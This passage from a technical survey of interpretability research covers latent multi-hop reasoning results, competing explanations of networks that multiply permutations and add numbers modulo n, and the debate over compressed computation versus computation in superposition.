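Models from 2025 and 2026 are much better at latent reasoning over real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) tested them with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Hardly anyone would have written about these two facts together, so there is much less need to search the corpus for text that links them.

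Greenblatt chose question types with so many possible intermediate and final answers that always giving the most common one would score below 5% for either step. Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president", because a model may treat the phrase as another name for Andrew Johnson, which would turn a two-step question into a one-step question.

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-step questions right. Two newer models did better, especially when the prompt added irrelevant filler, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. The figures are percentages:

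| Model | Two steps, no filler | Two steps, with filler | Three steps, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 34 |

The filler contains no reasoning, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. All the models scored at or near chance on four-step questions. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt marked as wrong any response that showed reasoning. He estimated a slightly less than 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated Gemini's scores.

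The choice of facts still affected scores. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on a subset with better-known facts, which supports the worry that filters favouring obscure facts make models look worse at reasoning. Gemini's score fell slightly, so the effect isn't universal.

Ordinary pretraining doesn't automatically produce these abilities, even at a fairly large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports training runs of up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, named another person born in the same year as each, and asked when one of these other people was born. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B did beat chance when the facts were in the prompt, but the tasks and training were different.

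The strongest results so far come from an informal test of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and compared Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In one series, the model had to find the inventor after whom a city's airport is named, count the letters in the surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the city harder to identify each time:

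| How the question identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

All four questions have the same answer, so a model that guessed a popular element should have scored about the same on each. The steady fall in scores suggests that Astra was working through all or most of the steps. Subramani ran each prompt only 20 to 50 times and picked these examples as especially instructive, so the percentages are rough. The API reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

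Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps, compared with two or three for Sol, and suspects the difference comes from Astra's looped design, which runs the same layers more than once. Looping also let Zhang and colleagues' small network use new facts as a second step, but nobody has tested whether looping explains Astra's results.

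## Multiplying permutations: one network, two published algorithms

Subramani had only GPT-6 Astra's answers as evidence. In the next case, researchers could inspect every weight of a tiny network that got almost every input right, but two teams published different accounts of how it worked.

The network multiplies (composes) two permutations of five objects, whereas the state-tracking experiments use long sequences of permutations. There are 14,400 possible pairs, few enough to test them all.

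In 2023, one team concluded that the network turns permutations into matrices and multiplies the matrices. In 2024, another team trained the same architecture on the same task and concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets. Neither procedure is a shortcut, because both give the correct answer on every input.

### Permutations, subgroups and cosets

We can write a permutation of three numbers as a list of where it sends 1, 2 and 3. For example, 213 sends 1 to 2, sends 2 to 1 and leaves 3 in place. To multiply 213 by 132, follow each number through both:

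- 1 goes to 2, then to 3.
- 2 goes to 1, then stays at 1.
- 3 stays at 3, then goes to 2.

The product is 312. Multiplying in the opposite order gives 231.

A subgroup is a set of permutations in which multiplying any two members gives another member. The permutations 123 and 132 form a subgroup, because both leave 1 in place and so do all their products. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. If we multiply 123 and 132 by 213, we get 213 and 231, which both send 1 to 2. The cosets of this subgroup sort all six permutations by where they send 1:

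| Where 1 goes | Permutations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 132 |
| 2 | 213, 231 |
| 3 | 312, 321 |

Putting the extra permutation first instead sorts them by which number goes to 1.

The permutations of five numbers that leave 1 in place form a subgroup with 24 members and five cosets. The 60 even permutations also form a subgroup, and the 60 odd ones are its only other coset. The full group has 156 subgroups in all.

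### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, based their account on representations. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix for their product. The simplest representation for permutations of five numbers uses 5 × 5 matrices, with a 1 in row i, column j if the permutation sends i to j, and 0 elsewhere.

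The trace of a matrix is the sum of the entries on its main diagonal. In the 5 × 5 grid, it counts the numbers that the permutation leaves in place. Only the permutation that moves nothing has a trace of 5.

The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the two inputs, a and b.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer, which gives the matrix for the product ab.
3. For each possible answer c, multiply that matrix by the one for the permutation that undoes c, and take the trace.

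If c is the right answer, undoing it cancels ab exactly and the trace is as high as it can be.

The network uses irreducible representations, which don't split into smaller ones. Permutations of five numbers have seven, and two matter most here. The sign representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix, obtained from its 5 × 5 permutation matrix by removing the part that is the same for every permutation. The trace of a representation is called its character, and for the standard representation it equals the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus 1.

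Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence from one network with 128 hidden neurons:

- Output scores: the characters of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores for the 120 possible answers.
- Input weights: the same two representations accounted for almost all of the weights that encode the inputs.
- Hidden neurons: 119 neurons used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 were always off. The researchers could also recover the matrix for ab from the neurons' activations, almost without error.
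- Ablations: removing the part of the activations that held the standard matrix for ab raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the parts that held the matrices for a and b separately made no difference.

They found the same pattern in small networks and transformers trained on seven multiplication tasks, including modular addition. But networks that differed only in their random starting weights often learned different representations.

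### The coset account

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines what individual neurons respond to. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the first permutation to a number that depends on the second, then applies ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples is a neuron that helps determine whether the product sends 1 to 5. It adds these values:

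| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the first permutation sends 1 to this number | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Value if the second permutation sends this number to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the first permutation sends 1 to 2. If the second sends 2 to 5, the product sends 1 to 5, and the values sum to 2 − 2 = 0. If the second sends 4 to 5 instead, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 and the neuron fires.

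The neuron misses some cases. If the second permutation sends 1 to 5, the sum is 2 − 4 = −2, and ReLU turns this into 0. A partner neuron with all the signs reversed would fire here. Both neurons output 0 only when the product sends 1 to 5.

When either neuron fires, the output layer lowers the scores of answers that send 1 to 5, relative to the others. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of numbers, and together they identify the product. A few other neurons handle the sign. One of them fires only if the first permutation is even and the second is odd, which makes the product odd.

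Stander and colleagues measured how much each neuron's input varied within the cosets of every subgroup. In 128 networks trained on permutations of five objects and 100 trained on permutations of six, over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. For most of these neurons, the variation within a coset was almost zero. Removing the neurons that didn't fit any subgroup left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

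### Where the accounts overlap

Stander and colleagues argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits cosets equally well. The main findings compare as follows:

| Finding | Matrix account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Output scores follow characters | Predicts it | Predicts it |
| Each neuron uses one representation | Predicts it | Explains it only partly |
| The hidden layer contains the product's matrix | Predicts it | Is compatible with it |
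| Neurons give nearly constant values within cosets | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |
| Neurons for the same coset affect the output alike | Doesn't predict it | Predicts it |

The correlation with characters could not separate the accounts because counting shared cosets gives the same scores. Suppose the product is 312 and a possible answer is 321. Both send 1 to 3, but they send 2 and 3 to different places, so they share one of the three cosets that describe where each number goes. Applying 312 and then undoing 321 gives 132, which leaves one number in place, so its permutation matrix has trace 1. The two counts always match because a number returns to its place exactly when the product and the possible answer send it to the same place. The character of the standard representation is this count minus 1.

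Recovering the product's matrix from the hidden layer has the same weakness. The 25 facts of the form "1 is sent to 5" are the 25 entries of the 5 × 5 grid. A network that computed these facts would contain the product's matrix even if it never multiplied two matrices. Chughtai and colleagues also replaced the neurons' activations with entries of the correct matrix, and the loss fell by 70%. The result shows that the output layer can use the matrix, but it doesn't show how the hidden layer obtained it.

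Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the network multiplied matrices, except for the single numbers of the sign representation. They also found that neurons for the same coset had similar effects on the output, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons with different cosets from closely related subgroups, the correlation was about 0, even though these neurons often shared a representation. This is good evidence that cosets matter, but it comes from observing the network rather than changing it.

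### Causal tests with a control

Stander and colleagues therefore changed the network in ways whose effects the coset account could predict. For example, reversing the signs of both inputs' values should do no harm, because values that cancelled before would still cancel, but reversing only one input's should ruin the calculation. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because each neuron would then fire for negative sums as well.

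The predictions were correct. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the tests on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole set and 0 alone, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. These are the average results of 128 runs on each task:

| Change | Permutations of five | Addition modulo 53 |
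|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the first sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

Every change had the same kind of effect on both tasks, and using the absolute value also lowered the loss on both. The tests could have refuted the coset account, but passing them is weak evidence for it.

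Stander and colleagues had also counted the absolute-value result as evidence against the matrix account, which doesn't predict it. But Chughtai and colleagues treat modular addition as a special case of their matrix algorithm, so the improvement in modular addition weakens this argument too. The matrix account doesn't specify how ReLU multiplies the matrices, so it makes no clear prediction about replacing ReLU.

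The control was the most useful of these tests. A designer can train the same architecture on a related task where the proposed mechanism is impossible. If a test still gives the predicted result on that task, it can't identify the mechanism.

### An account that combines the two

Wu and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. Wu and colleagues call this set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation, it consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each number being permuted.

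In the neuron that checks whether 1 goes to 5, the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 can be read as the positions of these five vectors along a line. In Wu and colleagues' account, all 25 neurons of this kind use the same line and therefore the same values, which the coset account didn't require.

With shared values, the 25 neurons work even without their partners. For any possible answer, five neurons check where it sends each number. Any of these that fires counts against the answer.

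1. If the answer is right, the values cancel in all five neurons, so none fires.
2. If it is wrong, the values fail to cancel in at least one neuron.
3. Across the five neurons, the first permutation supplies each value once and the second supplies the negative of each value once. The five sums therefore add up to 0.
4. If they add up to 0 but are not all 0, at least one is positive, so at least one neuron fires.

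The same reasoning explains the absolute-value result. ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value. The half-number terms add up to 0, so only the absolute values affect the comparison.

The account also explains why networks in the 2023 experiments learned the standard representation much more often than another one with 4 × 4 matrices. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

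### Checking an explanation by proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a guarantee about the network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores.
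3. Calculate the largest effect that the differences between the idealised and real networks could have on this lead.
4. Count the input pairs for which the lead is larger than that effect. The real network must be right on all of these.

A false explanation makes the guarantee weak but can't make it false, because the third step compares the explanation with the real weights. A good explanation should also make the calculation faster than testing every pair.

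On 100 networks trained to multiply permutations of five objects, testing every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the ρ-set method took 0.75 seconds. The ρ-set method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but close to 0% for about half. In many of these failures, values that the neurons should have shared differed between them, or some of the required neurons were missing. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

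The coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. This doesn't prove the account wrong, because Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal explanation into a calculation, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict. But the result fits their argument that the account leaves too much unspecified.

### Clock and pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In the Fourier method mentioned at the start, the network places the numbers around a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) compares two ways of using that circle:

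- The clock procedure adds the two angles, like turning a clock hand twice. This requires multiplying quantities from the two inputs.
- The pizza procedure averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. It then finds which pair of opposite slices contains that point. ReLU can do this easily, because it needs only absolute values.

Addition modulo 12 can be shown on an ordinary clock face. For 2 + 4, the clock procedure turns to 2 and then by another 4, reaching 6. The pizza procedure finds the midpoint between 2 and 4, which lies in the direction of 3, and doubling 3 gives 6. For 8 + 10, the midpoint lies in the direction of 9, and doubling 9 gives 18, which is also 6 modulo 12. The opposite directions 3 and 9 give the same answer, so the network needs only to identify which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint.

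The pizza procedure fails for 0 + 6 because the two points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The signal is also weak when the points are nearly opposite. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

The choice of architecture affects which procedure a transformer learns. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) obtained pizza networks by keeping attention uniform and clock networks by letting it adapt.

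They argue that both are versions of one algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the number that belongs to both cosets.

When the modulus is prime, this can't work exactly, so McCracken and colleagues propose approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron responds to one such set, and the network finds the answer where several sets overlap.

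In clock, pizza and simpler networks, the inputs to nearly all first-layer neurons followed a simple wave. In most settings, McCracken and colleagues could replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula. The number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, which has exact cosets, the networks tended to use them.

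This is good evidence that the networks have a common structure, but it doesn't make clock and pizza the same at every level. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. To find out which sums give a network a weak signal, a researcher still needs to know whether the network averages the points or adds the angles.

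They also suggest that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for all multiplication tasks of this kind. Their evidence beyond modular addition comes from Stander and colleagues' results on permutations, and they acknowledge that they didn't test the many cases in between.

### When several explanations pass the same test

The teams studying permutation multiplication disagreed about the same kind of network, whereas clock and pizza networks have different weights. A network's weights determine what it computes, but researchers can describe that computation in more than one way.

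Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of evidence leave only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, the parity of two bits. It was small enough for them to check every combination of neurons.

They tested two algorithms for XOR with interchange interventions, and both passed perfectly. Each algorithm also matched several sets of neurons. When they instead searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, they found many, each with several valid interpretations. Interchange interventions could separate the two parity networks described at the start because the comparison fixed which activation held the intermediate result. If researchers can choose that activation freely, one network may appear to contain both algorithms.

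Méloux and colleagues suggest we could accept several explanations if they all predict the network's behaviour or help us change it. Researchers who want a single explanation need stricter standards.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose one such standard in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They compare each step of an explanation with the matching part of the network, then run the steps in sequence to see whether small errors build up. Finally, they replace parts of the network with the explanation's steps and check that the output stays the same. They found that earlier studies of this kind had relied mainly on observation and hadn't tested for accumulating errors, but the Fourier account of modular addition passed their stricter tests.

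But even these tests depend on how finely researchers divide the network. If they treat the permutation network's whole hidden layer as one step that multiplies two matrices, they can't learn how ReLU does the multiplication.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) address the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour under study. If the two networks share an algorithm, each network's activations should be no more similar to its own variants' activations than to the other network's.

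They tried this on six hand-built algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two looked for repeated numbers. The researchers made 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same algorithm scored high on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against one another, and sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 against the two that looked for repeats.

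Sun and Toneva's method can't directly settle the permutation dispute, which is about two descriptions of the same network. The method measures how well a linear transformation can turn one network's activations into another's. Researchers could build one network by hand for each description and compare trained networks with both, but the coset facts and the entries of the product's matrix are already related by a linear transformation, so the measure might not tell the two apart.

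## Computing 100 functions with 50 neurons: an artefact in the labels

Each neuron in the permutation network helped to check one kind of fact. But in larger networks, a neuron often responds to several unrelated features, which are properties of the input such as the presence of a particular word. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

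Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. A later layer can check for a feature by measuring how far the activations point in its direction. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Researchers call these unwanted readings interference. A ReLU would remove them here because they are negative. But if two features are present, each with strength 1, their readings fall to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best with sparse features, which are absent most of the time.

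In a 2022 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. The network stored only the two most important features when the features were dense, but more than two when they were sparse.

A network might also compute in superposition, meaning that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could do this when it must report, for every pair of many on-off inputs, whether both are on. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, and the obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron.

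Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, and the neuron fires when at least two of them are on. To check whether both inputs in a pair are on, the network averages the neurons connected to both. Other inputs sometimes activate these neurons too, but if few inputs are on, the average is close to the right answer. The number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But the result applies to very large networks, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would find this solution.

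### A test case for a new method

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, wanted a trained example. They had developed a method that splits a network's weights into components, ideally one for each mechanism, and they needed networks with known mechanisms to test it on. They suspected that realistic networks often compute more functions than they have neurons, so they designed a small network that would have to do the same:

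1. There are 100 inputs. Each is usually 0, and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.
2. A fixed random matrix gives each input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions.
3. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its results to it.
4. The same matrix, transposed, reads 100 outputs from the stream.

For each input x, the label (the answer the network trains on) is x + ReLU(x). The stream already carries x to the output, so it seems the neurons only have to supply the 100 ReLU functions.

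Without superposition, 50 neurons could compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignore the rest. The cost of ignoring a function is easy to work out. The network supplies 0 instead of ReLU(x), so its squared error is ReLU(x)². When the input is active, x is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the average is:

½ ∫ ReLU(x)² dx from −1 to 1 = ½ × ⅓ ≈ 0.167

Half the functions have a loss of 0.167 and the other half have a loss of zero, so the average is 0.0833. The trained network's average loss was about 0.06. It also responded similarly to all 100 inputs, as if it were computing every function.

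Braun and colleagues suspected that the network's solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, but their experiments didn't settle the question. They therefore called what they had found "compressed computation" to distinguish it from computation in superposition.

### What the neurons really had to supply

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced the low score to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but any two typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading one input from the stream also picks up a little of the others.

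Let E be the matrix that puts the inputs into the stream and I the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Reading the stream back gives EᵀEx instead of x. If M = I − EᵀE, this equals x − Mx. The neurons have to make up the difference between that and the label:

x + ReLU(x) − (x − Mx) = ReLU(x) + Mx

The neurons' real target therefore had a second part, Mx, which adds a small amount of every other active input to each output. Bhagat and colleagues call M the mixing matrix. They trained a simpler network, with no residual stream, directly on ReLU(x) + Mx and reproduced the original results.

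An extra term might be expected to make the task harder. A smaller example shows how it can do the opposite. Take two inputs and a single neuron, and let one input at a time be 1 or −1. The mixing adds a third of each input to the other one's label:

| Active input | Labels without mixing | Labels with mixing |
|---|---|---|
| First is 1 | 1, 0 | 1, ⅓ |
| Second is 1 | 0, 1 | ⅓, 1 |
| First is −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −⅓ |
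| Second is −1 | 0, 0 | −⅓, 0 |

Without mixing, the neuron can respond to only one input, for a total squared error of 1 over the four rows. With mixing, it can fire whenever either input is 1 and send ⅔ to both outputs. Every error is then ⅓, and the total squared error falls to ⅔. The total falls because mixing makes the first two rows more alike, so one response fits both and the neuron doesn't have to compute two separate functions.

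If the mixing is stronger than ⅓, the errors in the last two rows grow faster than those in the first two shrink, and at ⅔ the total is back to 1.

### Removing the mixing

To test whether the mixing caused the low score, Bhagat and colleagues altered the mixing without changing the ReLU functions. With M set to 0, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs.

When only one input is active at a time, a network with 50 neurons and no bias terms can't do better than computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50. Suppose the active input equals 1, and each row of a table lists the 100 outputs for one choice of active input. The correct table has 1s on its diagonal and 0s everywhere else. Every row the network produces is a combination of the same 50 patterns, and by the Eckart–Young theorem from linear algebra, such a table has a total squared error of at least 50.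 Computing 50 functions and ignoring the rest gives exactly 50. So 0.0833 is the lowest possible score on the intended functions with one active input, and a score of 0.06 was a sign that the labels contained something else.

In the second test, Bhagat and colleagues replaced M with random numbers whose typical size ranged from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the numbers grew to about 0.03, then rose, as in the two-input example. When the random M was symmetric, like the original M, the results matched those of the original network almost exactly.

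The original M was therefore close to the most helpful size. The blog version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* calls this a coincidence, but Braun and colleagues write that they chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the benchmark at that width, while narrower streams did worse. Since the width sets the size of M, choosing the width by the score would have favoured a helpful amount of mixing.

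A third test examined a possible defence of the original claim, that the mixing only helped training find a good solution, which would then work without it. Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued its training on clean labels. The loss immediately jumped back to the benchmark, so training with mixing had not produced a solution that could compute the 100 functions without it.

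One weakness is that Bhagat and colleagues compare every result with 0.0833, a loss that a network computing half the functions would get only if the labels were clean. With the original M, such a network would score about 0.116 if it ignored the mixing. Bhagat and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark needs adjusting. The adjustment would increase the trained network's advantage, but it wouldn't affect the comparison on clean labels, which matters most.

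### What the weights show

The weights also point to the mixing. Because M is symmetric, it has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that it scales without turning. It scales about 50 of them by a positive amount and the other 50 by a negative amount. Almost everything the neurons read and wrote lay within the positively scaled directions. The neuron in the two-input example also responds to a positively scaled direction, the sum of the inputs.

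Bhagat and colleagues then built a network from M without any training. They factored M into two matrices, one of them with no negative entries, and used these as the weights. This network's loss was below 0.0833 for a range of mixing sizes, and rose and fell in a similar pattern to the trained network's. But its loss never got as low, and its weights were less sparse. The mixing clearly made the low score possible, but they couldn't say exactly how the trained network used it.

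They did explain why the role of sparsity had been confusing. Networks learned the solution that uses the mixing when up to about 5% of inputs were active during training, and a different solution when 20% or more were active. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on, so their results combined the two solutions.

The solution for dense inputs also beats the benchmark without superposition. It computes half the functions and adds a roughly constant amount to the other outputs, which brings them closer to their average value. A hand-built network that did this matched or beat the trained ones on clean labels.

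### Why the loss matters

Clean labels removed the artefact but didn't produce superposition. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) therefore also removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly ReLU(x), and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. Bushnaq, one of the original model's designers, had suggested changing the loss.

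The triangle of three features shows why this could work. Suppose one feature at a time is present with a strength of 1, and the network reads all three without a final ReLU. It can store two features and ignore the third, or store all three in a triangle and multiply each reading by ⅔:

| Solution | Errors | Average total squared error | Average total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store two features | 1 on one output, a third of the time | ⅓ | ⅓ |
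| Store three in a triangle | ⅓ on all three outputs, every time | ⅓ | 1/27 |

The two solutions have the same squared error. The fourth power penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, so the triangle has a much lower loss.

Linda and Phil, who posted under their first names in July 2026, independently found this tie under squared error, and another for four features in three dimensions. They suspected that with one active feature, all arrangements that use every dimension are tied, but they hadn't proved it. This follows from the argument about the table of outputs, provided that each arrangement has its best readout and all features are equally likely.

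Their experiments agree. When they trained small networks with one active feature and squared error, the arrangement of the features varied, often with two nearly on top of each other. Fourth-power loss gave a consistent pattern. With two active features, the results were less clear for every loss they tried.

The tie explains why training on clean labels gave superposition no advantage. The tie doesn't hold for the triangle if a ReLU follows the readout, because the ReLU removes the negative interference and leaves no error. Elhage and colleagues' network had a final ReLU, so a designer can't assume its behaviour will carry over to a network without one.

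### Evidence that the new network shares neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained their network with an average of two active inputs out of 100. They measured how evenly the errors were spread over the 100 functions by dividing the standard deviation of the errors by their mean. Squared error gave a ratio of 0.999, as expected if a network computes half the functions and ignores the others. Powers of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave ratios between 0.028 and 0.046, so the fourth power isn't special.

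The weights show that each input strongly activates a set of 5 to 7 neurons, its codeword, and slightly suppresses the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. To produce an output, the network reads mainly from the neurons in the corresponding input's codeword. Two codewords may share a neuron, but few pairs share many neurons, so the network can usually identify which input is active.

To test whether the codeword identifies the input, they moved one input's activation values onto another input's codeword. In every pair with codewords of equal length, the largest output then belonged to the input whose codeword was used.

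They also described the whole network with its codewords and only three numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the output. Since more than one explanation can fit the same network, a useful check is to build new networks from the description. They did this with codewords of their own design. The table gives each network's fourth-power loss relative to the trained network:

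| Network | Relative loss |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 |
| Best designed codewords, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Half the functions, constant added to the others | about 26 |
| Half the functions | about 28 |
| Random network | about 56 |

The designed codewords did best when every codeword had five neurons, every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, and the overlaps were small. Random codewords constrained only to have five neurons came out at 1.90. The particular codewords learned in training therefore don't seem to matter much, as long as the code has these three properties.

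The remaining difference of about 12% is only partly understood. The weights within a codeword vary. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. The output weights also differ slightly from what the description predicts.

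### How well it computes the functions

The comparison with 26 and 28 overstates the network's advantage, because both alternatives suit squared error. A stronger alternative would pair up the inputs and give each pair a neuron that sends half its value to each of the pair's outputs. With one active input, this replaces one error with two of half the size, which cuts the fourth-power loss to a quarter of that for computing half the functions. The trained network would still be about seven times better. Linda and Phil would not count the paired solution as superposition, because the two inputs in a pair share a direction and can't be distinguished by the network.

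The network's answers are also approximate. When one input is active and positive, the corresponding output is about 81% of what it should be. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that shrinking the active output reduces the leakage into the others. The Eckart–Young theorem implies that when the active output is at 81%, the other 99 must typically be wrong by at least 7% of the active input.

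The new network's total squared error is therefore no lower than that of a network that ignores half the functions. It makes many small errors instead of large errors on some functions. Whether that is better depends on what later layers have to compute. Small errors everywhere may be harmless if those layers only have to detect which inputs are active and roughly how strongly. The designer decides which kind of error matters more by choosing the loss, so the loss is as much a part of the task as the inputs and labels are.

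Restoring the random embedding, but not the residual connection, gave nearly identical results, so the embedding caused no trouble when only the neurons used it. The artefact arose because the residual connection sent the imperfectly recovered inputs straight to the output.

No one appears to have published a challenge to the new result, and Linda and Phil's work supports its account of the loss. Heimersheim co-authored the original model, the refutation and the repair, so no independent group has yet replicated the trained network.

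### Other trained examples

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim credit Alex Gibson with a trained example that appeared shortly before theirs. In *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), Gibson trains a small ReLU network to take a few tokens from a large vocabulary and assign equal probability to those tokens and none to the rest. The loss is KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct ones.

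A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items are in a set. Each item has a small group of positions, and adding the item marks all of them. The filter accepts an item as in the set if all its positions are marked. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it occasionally accepts one that isn't, because other items have marked all of its positions.

Gibson's network behaved this way. Its input weights gave each token a group of neurons, and its output weights used exactly the same groups. Its rare mistakes also fitted this explanation, since it wrongly included a token when the other tokens' groups together covered that token's whole group. Gibson calls the explanation incomplete because it doesn't fully account for how evenly the network divides the probability.

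An earlier network may also qualify. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the pairs task from Hänni and colleagues, with 100 inputs, three on at a time. A network with 1,000 neurons learned to detect all 4,950 pairs approximately. Newgas weighted the squared error in the loss so that pairs with neither input on, one on and both on counted equally as groups. Otherwise, pairs with neither on would have dominated training.

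Every neuron was connected to every input, unlike in the theoretical construction, where connections are sparse. Each weight was either small and positive or larger and negative. To check whether both inputs in a pair were on, the network added the outputs of the neurons that gave the two inputs the same weight and subtracted the outputs of those that gave them different weights. Leaving aside the other inputs, the total was 0 unless both were on. When 10 or more inputs were on, training started to produce cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs together.

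Whether this counts as computation in superposition depends on the definition. It does under Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's definition, which is computing more non-linear functions than there are neurons. Newgas reserves the term for networks whose inputs are already in superposition, and calls the rest compressed computation. By that definition, the main network trained with fourth-power loss doesn't qualify either, because each of its inputs has its own dimension.

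Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried two versions closer to the stricter definition. One squeezed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, and the other squeezed 1,000 inputs into 500 dimensions and used 500 neurons. Unevenness was 0.20 in the first and 0.06 in the second, well below the 0.999 of a network that ignores half its functions. They didn't check either network for codewords, so they describe these results only as indications of superposition.

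## Testing explanation methods when the planted answer is not the one used

Braun and colleagues built their network of 100 functions to test a new interpretability method, a common use of synthetic tasks. Researchers plant a cause in the data, train a network, and check whether the method reports that cause. If the network learned to reach the answer another way, the test gives a low score to a method that correctly reports this and a high score to one that wrongly reports the planted cause.

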